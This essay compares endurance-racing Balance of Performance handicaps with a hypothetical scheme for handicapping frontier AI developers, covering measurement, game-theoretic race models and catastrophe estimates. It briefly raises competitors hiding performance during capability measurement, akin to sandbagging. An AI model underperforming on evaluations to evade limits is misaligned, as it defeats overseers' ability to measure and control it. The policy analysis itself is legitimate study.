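# Balance of Performance in endurance racing as a model for limiting frontier AI capabilities

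## What Balance of Performance is and why it might be applied to AI

Balance of Performance (BoP) is a system of handicaps in motor racing. A championship's organisers set a minimum weight, power limit and energy allowance for each manufacturer's car, so that cars of very different design have the same potential on the track. One of its most prominent uses is in the top class of the World Endurance Championship (WEC), the series that includes the 24 Hours of Le Mans.

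The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs motor sport worldwide, runs the WEC and sets its handicaps jointly with the Automobile Club de l'Ouest (ACO), the French club that organises Le Mans. They created the championship in 2012, according to TotalEnergies' *WEC rules*. At Le Mans, the championship's main race, three drivers share each car for 24 hours on a 13.6-kilometre circuit, which the fastest cars lap in about three and a half minutes.

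### Two rulebooks, one class

The top class has been called Hypercar since 2021, and manufacturers can enter it under either of two sets of rules. Under the Le Mans Hypercar (LMH) rules, a manufacturer designs the whole car and can choose to include a hybrid system, which drives the front axle. Under the Le Mans Daytona h (LMDh) rules, it buys the chassis from one of four suppliers (Dallara, Ligier, Multimatic or Oreca), adds its own engine and bodywork, and uses a standard hybrid system that drives the rear axle. LMDh is cheaper, according to Motor Sport's *What is a Le Mans Hypercar?* (2026). Both kinds of car must weigh at least 1,030 kg and may produce at most 500 kW (about 670 horsepower), according to 24 Hours of Le Mans' *The 2026 Hypercar class preview* (2026).

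Those shared limits allow very different cars. Toyota's has a 3.5-litre turbocharged V6 at the back and an electric motor at the front. Aston Martin's has a 6.5-litre V12 and rear-wheel drive, and races without a hybrid system. Without BoP, one would almost certainly be faster than the other, and BoP exists to cancel that difference. Thierry Bouvet, the ACO's technical delegate, says it compensates for differences in aerodynamics, centre of gravity, refuelling time and whether a car has two-wheel or four-wheel drive. It does not compensate for poor strategy, a bad choice of tyres or a driver who is off form, he told the journalist Thibaut Villemant in *What the WEC is risking with its Hypercar balancing measures*.

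Before a car races, it has to pass homologation, the official inspection and approval of its design. The organisers test the car in a wind tunnel, scan its bodywork and measure its engine's output to check that the results fall within a permitted range. The design is then frozen. The FIA's *Hypercar explained* (2023) describes the approach as "controlling performance outcome instead of setting design or geometrical restrictions". This looks interesting for AI partly because a regulator might be able to limit how capable a model is without knowing how best to build it or wanting to prescribe how.

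### From one Maserati to the whole grid

The idea is older than the Hypercar class. Max Mosley, then president of the FIA, suggested balancing grand touring (GT) cars as early as 1993, when it was "a complete heresy", the race promoter Stéphane Ratel recalled in Motul's *The essence of Grand Touring* (2018). The chance to try it came in 2004, when Maserati's MC12, which used Ferrari's Formula 1 technology, looked far quicker than anything else in the FIA GT Championship. Ratel asked Mosley what to do, and Mosley advised him to let the car in and balance it. Peter Wright, the FIA's technical adviser, worked out how to balance the cars.

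So BoP at this level began as a handicap on a single dominant competitor and only later became the founding principle of a whole category. GT racing had grown expensive, and its promoters feared that a few manufacturers would dominate and the rest would leave. Ratel thought conventional rulebooks were part of the problem, because manufacturers spent heavily on engineers and ended up with cars that were all alike. His answer was GT3, a class for cars derived from existing road models, with running costs expected to be about a third of those in the class above.

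GT World Challenge Australia's *GT3 at 20* reports that Ratel and the FIA presented GT3 in Monte Carlo on 2 December 2005. The next day, one experienced driver, Christophe Bouchut, drove eight different models around the Paul Ricard circuit in four and a half hours to give the organisers a common benchmark. The first race, at Silverstone in May 2006, had 44 cars.

The top class at Le Mans took much longer to adopt Balance of Performance. Its previous formula, LMP1, had become a spending contest. Jalopnik's *The Coolest Racing Series In The World Got Too Expensive* gives estimates of nearly $250 million a year for Audi, over $200 million for Porsche and around $100 million for Toyota. Nissan, Audi and Porsche then left within three years, leaving Toyota as the only major brand in the class, according to *ACO outlines WEC, Le Mans hypercar class regulations for 2020*. Villemant describes Toyota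 as racing alone against private teams from 2018 to 2022, though Peugeot joined partway through the 2022 season.

Before adopting BoP, the organisers used a scheme called Equivalence of Technology for the 2018-19 season. It was meant to let the private teams' non-hybrid cars keep up with a Toyota hybrid that had been in development since 2012, but the results disappointed the organisers. Bouvet said in an interview with 24 Hours of Le Mans that the non-hybrid cars had reached their physical limits, as their engines could not produce more power and the cars could not be made any lighter. This is a general problem with levelling, because an organiser can slow a fast car almost at will but can speed up a slow one only within its physical limits.

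The first plan for the class that would replace LMP1 was to set the same limits for everyone. In 24 Hours of Le Mans' *FIA WEC*, the ACO's sporting director, Vincent Beaumesnil, argued that a manufacturer that reached the limits would see no point in spending more. Asked whether this was just another BoP, he said flatly that it was not, because the aim was to curb spending, not to balance the cars. By June 2019 the plan had changed. Kilbey (2019) reported in *INSIGHT* that the new rules would admit both hybrid prototypes and non-hybrid cars derived from road models, and that BoP would replace Equivalence of Technology. Common limits cap every car at the same level, but they do little to help a design that falls short of it.

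Saving money remained the main motive. Sportscar365 reported that the FIA was targeting a budget of roughly €25-30 million for teams in the new class, a quarter of an LMP1 hybrid team's. Marek Nawarecki, the FIA's circuit sport director, later told Villemant that BoP was "one of the only ways to slow down the development race". A manufacturer has little reason to pay for an advantage if it knows the organisers will cancel it.

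The manufacturers came back. According to FIA WEC figures, seven entered in 2023 and nine in 2024. There were eight in 2025 and eight again in 2026, after Porsche left and the Korean brand Genesis joined. Villemant, a critic of Balance of Performance, concedes that the grid would be smaller without it.

It is harder to say how much of this BoP caused. The LMDh rulebook made entry cheaper over the same period, and a car built to either rulebook can also race in the main American endurance series. Half of the 2026 manufacturers (Alpine, BMW, Cadillac and Genesis) built LMDh cars. BoP also doesn't limit costs by itself, and Motor Sport notes that LMH has no hard cost cap. The cars are also slower than the ones they replaced. The fastest qualifying lap at Le Mans in 2025 was more than eight seconds slower than the record Toyota set with its LMP1 car in 2017.

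### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Those relevant here are mostly large language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Their capability comes from several sources, only some of which are fixed by the time a developer declares the model finished.

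The first stage is pre-training. The developer feeds a neural network a vast amount of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the network predicts that data well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. More compute and data have fairly consistently produced better models, and the expense has kept the work in the hands of a few companies, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*.

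The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and feedback so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and works through hard problems in steps. Post-training used to be a small final step, but since late 2024 it has become a large and costly phase.

Running a finished model is called inference, and the computation it requires is called inference compute. A user can apply more of it to the same question by letting the model reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and combine them. This can make a large difference to how well the model performs. Goemans and colleagues cite a small model, Qwen3-4B, that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers gave it a better method of using extra inference compute.

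Scaffolding, the software, tools and instructions that let a model act and work over many steps, can also improve performance. For example, Google DepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw, the first time an agent of this kind had done so. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from inference compute, scaffolding or access to special data and equipment. These gains cost little compared with pre-training, and people outside the developer can make them. The racing equivalent would be a car to which any buyer could add fifty horsepower after it had passed inspection.

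It also matters whether a model is used internally or released to the public. Public release takes two forms. The developer may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which it can later restrict or withdraw. Or it may publish the parameters, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and there is no practical way to withdraw it. A developer can also use a new model inside the company, for instance for its own AI research, before outsiders have access or without ever giving them access. A regulator that looked only at products on sale could therefore miss the most capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, addresses this gap. One option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended, so the public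 would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers did.

### The proposal

BoP for AI might involve an authority measuring rival developers' frontier models at regular intervals. If one developer were ahead, the authority would limit only that developer or its model, and it would revise the limits as the ranking changed to keep all the rivals within agreed bounds. Such an individual limit is a capability handicap, whereas a capability ceiling is a level that no developer's model may exceed.

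Nobody appears to have proposed BoP for AI by name, and no government or company has adopted it as policy. The comparison is an analogy that still needs to be tested.

The closest proposal to Balance of Performance may be another option from the AI Futures Project. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power (for example, 70%) to serving outside customers and a further share to safety research that they publish. The government would measure the capabilities of the leading models, including internal ones, and adjust the minimums accordingly. The FIA and ACO similarly use measurements to adjust their limits. But the minimums would be the same for every company, which the group considers an advantage because a government could not use such a rule to punish a company it disliked.

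A capability handicap lacks that protection because it singles out one firm by design. The firm has only the authority's word and data to show that the reason was capability and not politics. Motor Sport mentions a similar suspicion in racing, where some fans speculate that the handicaps are there to give every manufacturer its turn to win.

Nawarecki's point about incentives supports the idea. If AI developers hurry because each hopes to get ahead and stay there, a credible promise to cancel any lead should reduce some of that urgency. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* seeks the same effect through openness about the models that labs use internally, arguing that this would make racing less profitable without a regulator having to judge whether each model is safe. BoP would require more of the regulator, who would have to assess every model's capabilities repeatedly.

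It is also unclear how far the incentive would carry over to AI. A car maker with a balanced car still gets a fair chance at Le Mans and the publicity that goes with it, which may be most of what it wanted. An AI company held level with its rivals gets no obvious equivalent. Levelling can also reduce effort as well as spending. Villemant remembers someone at Peugeot Sport saying, at the start of its Hypercar programme, that if the car turned out slow, BoP would bring it up to the others. Racing people tend to take that as a criticism of the sport, but a regulator who wanted to slow AI development might see reduced effort as a reason to adopt BoP.

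An authority that wanted to try this would have six jobs to do, more or less in this order:

1. It would have to choose its aim, which could be closer competition between developers or lower risk from all of them.
2. It would have to fix the object of regulation, so that the system it limits is still the system it measured.
3. It would have to measure capability finely enough to tell who is ahead, and by how much.
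4. It would have to set the handicap, and so find something that does to a model what ballast does to a car.
5. It would have to catch competitors who hide their performance while it is measuring them.
6. It would have to run the scheme from one year to the next, with the power to impose limits, the means to check them and some answer to developers who stay outside.

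## How the FIA and ACO calculate each car's handicap

The FIA and ACO already have a working routine for measuring competitors and setting their handicaps, although they keep revising it. They calculate new figures for each circuit. They first use a car's design to estimate how fast it should be there, then correct the estimate using its lap times from recent races.

### From the wind tunnel to the starting grid

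At the start of 2024 Bouvet described three components of the calculation to Villemant. The first is a set of homologation parameters, the physical data from each car's inspection. These include drag (the air resistance that slows the car on the straights), downforce (the air pressure that pushes it onto the road and lets it corner faster), centre of gravity, fuel consumption and drivetrain type. For 2026 every Hypercar was tested in the Windshear wind tunnel in North Carolina, which reset these parameters, according to Sportscar365's *ACO's Famin Defends New "Black Box" BoP Approach*.

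Simulation software then uses the data to make a prediction for each circuit. Drag matters most on tracks with long straights, and downforce on tracks with fast corners, so the same two cars may need different handicaps at Le Mans and São Paulo.

For the second component, the organisers compare the best car built to each rulebook, LMH and LMDh, and adjust the figures so that either type can win.

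The third, manufacturer compensation, is based on lap times in recent races. The organisers compare manufacturers using an average of each one's best cars, because two cars from the same team can differ noticeably. Drivers often go slower on purpose to save tyres or fuel. In April 2026, Bruno Famin, the ACO's deputy director of competition, said his staff remove those laps first, and he called the selecting and cleaning "a big task" (Kilbey, 2026, *Moving target*). Deciding which laps to remove takes some judgement, even if software does the arithmetic.

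In outline, the calculation looks like this:

handicap at a circuit = estimate from design data + LMH/LMDh correction + correction from race laps

Outsiders can't reproduce the calculation because the organisers keep the homologation parameters secret and have not published how they convert a gap in lap time into kilograms and kilowatts. Even the manufacturers never received a full explanation of the 2024 version, according to Autosport's *How WEC's manufacturers shared honours in 2024* (2024).

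### From a window to full convergence

In 2023 the organisers relied mostly on simulation and could change the handicaps only at set points in the season. For 2024 they moved to a more reactive system that allowed changes from race to race. They worked out an average lap time from the fastest 20% of race laps and set a window of 0.2% either side of it. At São Paulo, where a race lap takes a little under 90 seconds, that allows less than 0.18 seconds either way. They also wanted the quickest LMH and the quickest LMDh to be within 0.2% of each other.

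The organisers adjusted the manufacturer compensation only for cars outside the window. Autosport reports that they had promised to slow down cars that were too fast more quickly than they sped up cars that were too slow. Engineers still had a reason to improve their car, because the team could keep any gain up to the fast edge of the window.

That incentive largely disappeared in 2025, when the organisers replaced the window with what Bouvet called "100% convergence", meaning that every car should be capable of exactly the same lap time. They also adopted a new measure, which combined a car's ten best laps with the average of its best 60%.

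In a 242-lap race, the change from the best 20% of laps to the best 60% increased the sample from about 48 laps, nearly all on fresh tyres, to about 145, many of them on worn tyres. A car that was gentle on its tyres now looked faster in the data and received a larger handicap. Bouvet said this was deliberate, because LMH and LMDh cars still differed in how they wore their tyres, and that the manufacturers had been closely involved. Villemant thought it was a mistake, because looking after tyres is part of endurance racing and averaging so many laps also partly evens out differences between drivers. He considered Toyota the clear loser.

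The organisers have also kept changing how many past races they count. For the first part of 2024 they used only the most recent race, and after Le Mans they used the last three. In 2025 they began with the last three, moved to each car's best two of the last three, and then to the last two. No number is obviously right, because counting more races reduces the distortion from one unusual race but can leave a car that has just improved with an outdated handicap for months.

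Famin said the 2026 method was essentially the same as in 2025, with a first layer based on design data and then a rolling BoP, which recalculates handicaps during the season from performance in recent races. Some races from 2025 would still count, despite new tyres and wind-tunnel figures, because he considered the differences small. He did not say how many races or laps the organisers were using, and they stopped publishing the tables. The 2026 rules also allow success handicaps, which add weight or reduce power after good results, regardless of the car's measured potential. The organisers have chosen not to use them for now. Famin told Sportscar365 that with only eight races, they would produce "a sandbagging championship", in which teams hid their speed to avoid the penalties.

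### New cars and Le Mans

When a car has never raced, the organisers have no lap times to correct, so they assume it is as fast as the best car in its class was in each race they are counting. They replace those figures with the car's own as it competes. "We protect ourselves from any kind of surprises," Famin said. Aston Martin's Valkyrie, for example, joined in Qatar at the start of 2025. For the next race, at Imola, the organisers used the best cars' times from the last two races of 2024 and the Valkyrie's own times from Qatar. Genesis started under the same rule in 2026.

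The rule deliberately errs against new cars by treating them as level with the leader. The Valkyrie was at the back of the field on pace in its first three races, according to Only Endurance. By July the organisers had given it the lowest weight and highest power in the table. An AI authority would also have to make an assumption about each new model before testing it, and under the racing approach it would assume the model was as capable as the leading one.

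The organisers exclude Le Mans from the rolling calculation. Manufacturers want to win Le Mans most, so if earlier results affected its handicaps, teams would have good reason to go slowly in the races before it. The organisers also leave out Le Mans lap times when they calculate the handicaps for the next race. *How Ferrari's reduced six-way WEC fights to half-duels at best* (Villemant, 2025) explains that they set the 2025 Le Mans handicaps from the homologation parameters and also aimed to give every car the same top speed. In April 2026 Famin would not say whether Le Mans would have its own BoP again. He preferred the manufacturers not to know how it would work.

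### The six settings

Until the end of 2025, the organisers published a table before each race that listed up to six settings for each car. The simplest is minimum weight. A heavier car accelerates, brakes and corners more slowly, and tends to wear its tyres faster.

The next two settings concern power. One is the maximum below 250 km/h, which can be as high as 520 kW, although general descriptions of the class give 500 kW. The other is a percentage that the organisers add or subtract above 250 km/h. They introduced it at Le Mans in 2024 to even out the cars' top speeds and acceleration on the straights. Two cars can have the same lap time even if one is faster on the straights and the other in the corners, and the first will overtake much more easily.

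Toyota had this problem in 2024. Its car had become so heavy and short of power that it was sluggish out of corners, according to Villemant. At Austin it finished second through pit strategy and careful use of its tyres, without overtaking any direct rivals on the track.

The fourth setting is the energy, in megajoules (MJ), that a car may use in a stint, the period between two refuelling stops. A more powerful car uses its allowance faster. At a constant 516 kW, 904 MJ would last about 29 minutes, while at 480 kW, 893 MJ would last about 31. Real stints are longer because drivers spend much of each lap braking or cornering. By setting the energy separately, the organisers can stop a car from gaining an advantage just by going further between stops.

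The fifth applies only to hybrids with an electric motor at the front. Below a set speed (190 km/h for all three such cars in 2025), the motor may not drive the front wheels. This limits the extra grip that four-wheel drive would give these cars out of slow corners.

The last setting is additional docking time, about a second added to refuelling. Engines differ in efficiency, so some cars need more fuel to deliver the same energy and take longer to fill. Aston Martin's V12 had no added time in 2025, while the LMDh cars had 1.0 second and the front-hybrid cars had 1.2 seconds.

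### A worked example: São Paulo, July 2025

The São Paulo table in the FIA's *Balance of Performance for Hypercar category* (2025) shows the settings together. In the table below, the three columns for power above 250 km/h and power per tonne are calculated from the FIA's figures.

| Car | Minimum weight (kg) | Power below 250 km/h (kW) | Change above 250 km/h | Power above 250 km/h (kW) | kW per tonne, below | kW per tonne, above | Energy per stint (MJ) |
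|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine | 1,051 | 512 | −5.5% | 484 | 487 | 460 | 892 |
| Aston Martin | 1,030 | 520 | 0.0% | 520 | 505 | 505 | 919 |
| BMW | 1,058 | 505 | −0.4% | 503 | 477 | 475 | 904 |
| Cadillac | 1,040 | 516 | −1.7% | 507 | 496 | 488 | 904 |
| Ferrari | 1,069 | 480 | +5.6% | 507 | 449 | 474 | 893 |
| Peugeot | 1,030 | 520 | −6.0% | 489 | 505 | 475 | 897 |
| Porsche | 1,053 | 501 | +0.4% | 503 | 476 | 478 | 905 |
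| Toyota | 1,069 | 485 | +7.2% | 520 | 454 | 486 | 903 |

These calculations assume that the percentage is relative to the car's own power limit below 250 km/h, and Ferrari's figures for Le Mans a month earlier confirm this. The car weighed 1,042 kg there and had 515 kW below 250 km/h and 2.9% less above it. *WEC 2025 BoP analysis* (Stritzke, 2026) gives its weight-to-power ratio as 2.023 kg per kW below that speed, which is 1,042 divided by 515, and 2.084 above it, which is 1,042 divided by 97.1% of 515.

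At low speed, the Cadillac had 10.5% more power for its weight than the Ferrari. At high speed, where both cars had about 507 kW, the Cadillac's advantage was 2.9% and came entirely from its lower weight.

Figures this far apart can still be meant to make the cars equally fast, because speed depends on more than power and weight. A car that has less drag, has more downforce or wears its tyres less needs less power to set the same lap time. Peugeot and Aston Martin, for example, had the most power for their weight at low speed, but neither was a favourite to win. The organisers could not make Peugeot's car any lighter or give it more low-speed power.

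Cadillac's and Ferrari's figures moved further apart in July because of data from earlier races. Compared with Spa in May, Cadillac gained 15 kW at low speed and lost 2 kg, while Ferrari lost 9 kW and gained 12 kg. Ferrari had won at Imola and Spa. Cadillac had been slow at both but quick in Qatar, and the organisers had just started to count only the last two races. The Race's *Winners and losers from WEC's mixed-up São Paulo 6 Hours* points out that this removed Cadillac's best result from the calculation. Alpine had been strong at Imola and Spa, so it gained 8 kg and lost 8 kW.

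Ferrari lost power only at low speed. Its power gain above 250 km/h rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, which kept its high-speed power at about 507 kW.

Cadillac finished first and second. The winning car finished 57 seconds ahead of the other Cadillac, according to the FIA's WEC race report, despite a penalty that sent it through the pit lane. Two Porsches came next, then a BMW and both Peugeots. The best Ferrari was eighth and the best Alpine ninth. Both factory Ferraris and both Toyotas finished outside the top ten, at a circuit where Toyota had won by over a minute the year before.

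The Race wrote that the handicaps seemed to dictate 90% of the outcome. That is an impression, not a measurement, and there were other reasons for Ferrari's poor result. São Paulo had never suited its car, and Ferrari reported that one factory car had to stop for repairs after a collision. But that car had started only 14th, and there was no safety car to shuffle the order. It is hard to believe that the cars had equal potential that weekend.

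The organisers then adjusted Cadillac's handicap in the opposite direction. For the last race of the season, in Bahrain, the October edition of *Balance of Performance for Hypercar category* (2025) set the car at 1,063 kg and 486 kW, which was 23 kg more and 30 kW less than in São Paulo. This cut its advantage over Ferrari in power-to-weight ratio at low speed from 10.5% to 0.7%. Cadillac finished sixth, which The Race's *Winners and losers from WEC's Bahrain title-decider* described as a good result given the car's clear lack of performance.

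### The record since 2024

The list of winners makes BoP look successful. In 2024, Porsche and Toyota won three races each and Ferrari won two. In 2025, five of the eight manufacturers won, with Ferrari taking the first four races and Cadillac, Porsche, Alpine and Toyota then winning one each. In 2026, Toyota and BMW won the first four races between them. Ferrari won at Austin, according to the FIA's *WEC* report. Cadillac won the final race at Monza, where Toyota secured the drivers' title (Persad, 2026, *Cadillac takes victory as Toyota and TF Sport secure titles*).

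Some of the statistics make the competition look more even than it was. *Le Mans 2026* (2026) reports that a different model of car won each of the seven races before Le Mans in 2026, but two of those models were Toyotas, the old one and its successor. FIA WEC's *The story of the season so far* (2026) emphasizes that four different cars won the first four races of that year, but they came from only two manufacturers, and half of the eight manufacturers had not yet had a car in the top three.

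A varied list of winners also doesn't prove that the cars were equal in any one race. If the organisers help one car too much in July and another in September, the two races will have different winners but both will be lopsided. The second half of 2025 may have been partly like this, though rain at Austin also affected the results. A better test is to compare the cars' lap times within each race.

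By that test, BoP worked badly in the first half of 2025. *Only Endurance* applied a close version of the official lap-time formula to the first three races and found Ferrari quickest in all of them. The most likely explanation is that the calculation was out of date. Ferrari had learned over the winter how to get more from its car, but its handicap for Qatar was based on races in 2024. After Ferrari finished first, second and third in Qatar, Stritzke calculates that its handicap became slightly lighter for Imola, going from 2.070 kg per kW to 2.057. Only one of the three races used to calculate the Imola handicap had featured the improved Ferrari.

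Some rivals suspected that Ferrari had held back in late 2024 to get a better starting handicap. Watkins (2025) doubts this in *WEC 2025 season review*, because Ferrari had the fourth-fastest car in the last race of 2024 and the third- and fourth-fastest at Austin. Either way, the organisers didn't adjust the handicap enough to offset the car's speed until July, when Ferrari had already won half the season's races. A similar delay would be a bigger problem in AI, where the leading developers improve their models much faster than manufacturers improve a Hypercar.

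Le Mans in 2025 exposed a different weakness. The organisers aimed for equal top speeds and gave Ferrari the worst weight-to-power ratio in the field above 250 km/h, but the three Ferraris still ranked first, second and fifth for top speed. They also had the best average lap times, and rivals said their simulations could not account for Ferrari's speed on the straights. The winning Ferrari finished only 14 seconds ahead of a Porsche, but according to Villemant it had spent over three minutes longer in the pit lane.

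The field seems to have been closer in 2026. At Imola, the first race, the cars were nearer to each other in the final part of qualifying than ever before, and the field looked "promisingly balanced", according to RACER's *Toyota's century* (2026). The most detailed evidence comes from Le Mans, where *2026 Le Mans 24h analysis* (2026) averaged the best 60% of each car's laps. The fastest car from each manufacturer compared as follows:

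| Manufacturer | Rulebook | Average lap | Gap to fastest | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | LMH | 3:28.059 | – | – |
| Cadillac | LMDh | 3:28.294 | 0.235 s | 0.11 |
| BMW | LMDh | 3:28.377 | 0.318 s | 0.15 |
| Ferrari | LMH | 3:28.939 | 0.880 s | 0.42 |
| Alpine | LMDh | 3:29.166 | 1.107 s | 0.53 |
| Genesis | LMDh | 3:29.271 | 1.212 s | 0.58 |
| Aston Martin | LMH | 3:29.660 | 1.601 s | 0.77 |
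| Peugeot | LMH | 3:30.925 | 2.866 s | 1.38 |

Seven of the eight manufacturers were within 0.8% of the fastest, and the top three were within about a third of a second, which is impressively close for cars with such different engines and layouts. LMDh and LMH cars are also well mixed in the order. Toyota had warned before the race of a "two-class" split between them, according to a headline in *WEC June 2026 News Archive* (2026), but there is no sign of one here. Still, an LMH car has won every Le Mans since the first LMDh cars arrived in 2023.

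According to another headline in the same archive, Ferrari complained that the field had been "unbalanced" from the first day. The complaint was justified by the organisers' own standards. Full convergence would mean no gaps at all, and even the more forgiving 2024 window, applied to the averages above, would have included only three manufacturers. Toyota, Cadillac and BMW would have been too fast, and Aston Martin and Peugeot too slow. Ferrari itself would have been inside the window. It had lost its 2025 advantage and was slower than the leaders, but its pace was about average for the field.

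Lap times are still an imperfect guide to a car's potential, because they also depend on things BoP is not meant to equalise. The Toyota that won was only the fourth-fastest car on this measure. The fastest was the other Toyota, which lost time to a penalty and brake repairs. The winner had a puncture and a faulty sensor, but it recovered partly because safety cars erased the leaders' advantage. Strategy had earlier helped both Toyotas, which started 14th and 15th in their class. The team changed the timing of their first pit stops to get them away from traffic, according to the FIA's *WEC* (2026) report.

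The winning margin was 10.9 seconds, the closest outright finish in the championship's history. This is weak evidence for BoP, because a late safety car had turned the race into a contest of about five hours. The pace over those last hours is stronger evidence, as the winning Toyota and the best Cadillac averaged 3:27.260 and 3:27.266 over their 50 fastest laps, a difference of 0.006 seconds.

BMW's two cars show why it is risky to read too much into such numbers. They were the same model under the same handicap, yet one was 1.1 seconds a lap slower over the best 60% of laps. BMW blamed traffic. The slower car also retired early and missed the faster track conditions on Sunday, but it had already been about six tenths slower in practice. The year before, the same entry had been faster than the other by more than four tenths. At Le Mans the 2024 window would be only about 0.8 seconds wide,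 so the organisers are trying to match different designs more closely than two cars of the same design sometimes match each other.

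## Deciding what to equalise: closer competition or lower risk

The FIA and ACO aim to equalise how fast each car could lap a given circuit. An AI regulator would first have to choose its goal, and it could reasonably choose any of three. The first is parity, which keeps rival developers' models close to one another in capability. The second is a ceiling, which caps every model at the same level. The third is slower progress across the whole field, whatever the gaps between models.

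BoP is a tool for parity, but people who want to limit frontier AI are mostly worried about risk, and a field can be equal and dangerous, or unequal and safe. Suppose, on an invented scale, that existing safeguards can handle any model scoring up to 60:

| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Gap, first to last | Best model against the safe level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and dangerous | 91 | 90 | 88 | 3 | 31 above |
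| Unequal and safe | 55 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 5 below |

A parity rule that allowed a five-point gap would restrict developers only in the second field, while a ceiling of 60 would restrict them only in the first. The pace of improvement matters because both models and safeguards change over time. If the safe level rises by 5 points a year and developer A's model in the second field improves by 15, the model becomes unsafe after six months. If it improves by only 5 points a year, it stays safe.

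Parity can still reduce risk by chance. If three models score 70, 55 and 50, lowering the leader to its nearest rival's score would bring them all under 60, but if they score 90, 80 and 80, all three would still be well above 60.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the same distinction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical model of two competing firms. In the model, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate. There is no risk below the threshold, however large the gap between the firms. The gap affects risk only by changing what each firm does next.

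### The case for taking back the gains

If Nawarecki's point about development spending also applies to AI, a parity rule like BoP would slow AI development as a side effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the best theoretical support. It models three labs progressing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

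A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The amount it demands is

threshold = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab dislikes waiting), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values (three labs, 0.25%, 0.075 and one half) the first term is 0.75% a month and the second is 7.5%. Almost all of the reluctance to slow down therefore comes from the contest. A handicap that reliably cancelled every lead would, in effect, set κ to zero, and one that worked half the time might halve it. Gan calculates both cases, though not with BoP in mind:

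| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Early arrival earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One research limit for all, set in the labs' joint interest | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

On these figures, even a mediocre BoP would be well worth having. But the figures describe a scenario, and some of the result follows from its assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The effect attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, but if Gan first makes each lab bear the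 full danger of its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of it. Finally, research shares of 0.33% or 0.06% amount to stopping, and it is hard to imagine any company choosing that.

Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' calculations, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with racing. A car maker has no other use for a prototype that laps Le Mans a second faster, but an AI developer can sell a better model whether or not it is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh include this revenue. In their model, a firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a firm that advances one unit alone multiplies its profit by 1.65. If its rival advances just as far, each still multiplies its profit by 1.22.

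BoP would remove the first kind of gain but not the second. Three developers that improved at the same rate, however fast, would never trigger a handicap, and all three would earn more. Developers would therefore probably slow development somewhat under a credible parity rule, but there is no good reason to expect them to slow it as much as car makers do. Even car makers keep developing under BoP. Ferrari won Le Mans three times with its current Hypercar and is still replacing it for 2027, according to *Ferrari träumt von 2030er Hypercar-Reglement ohne BoP* (Mueller, 2026).

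### Helping the slower competitors

Villemant notes that BoP also gives slower cars a boost. An extra 15 kW for a Cadillac is harmless, but the AI equivalent would be to give a weaker developer better methods, more computing power or a rival's model. If the capability is dangerous, the regulator would be spreading it.

Awkwardly, the version of parity that does best in Gan's model is of this kind. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each would bear the full danger of its own research, because its findings would move everyone forward. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common limit. Gan points out that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. People who want to misuse a model can also read the published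 findings.

Bringing more developers up to the front could make matters worse even without misuse. In Gan's calculations, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. An AI authority could avoid this by only slowing leaders down, but it would then leave out the half of BoP that helps slower cars and keeps weaker manufacturers in the championship.

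### The race to the precipice

Slowing only the leader has its own drawback, which appears in the best-known model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first success ends the race. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

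A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then takes the precautions that are best for it given the others' choices, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader is safe from being overtaken as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means that the most caution it can afford is

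s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 the risk is 70%, and if the top two teams are exactly level it is 100%. So "100% convergence", the target the FIA and ACO adopted in 2025, is the worst possible outcome in this model.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by their result on information. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

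| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
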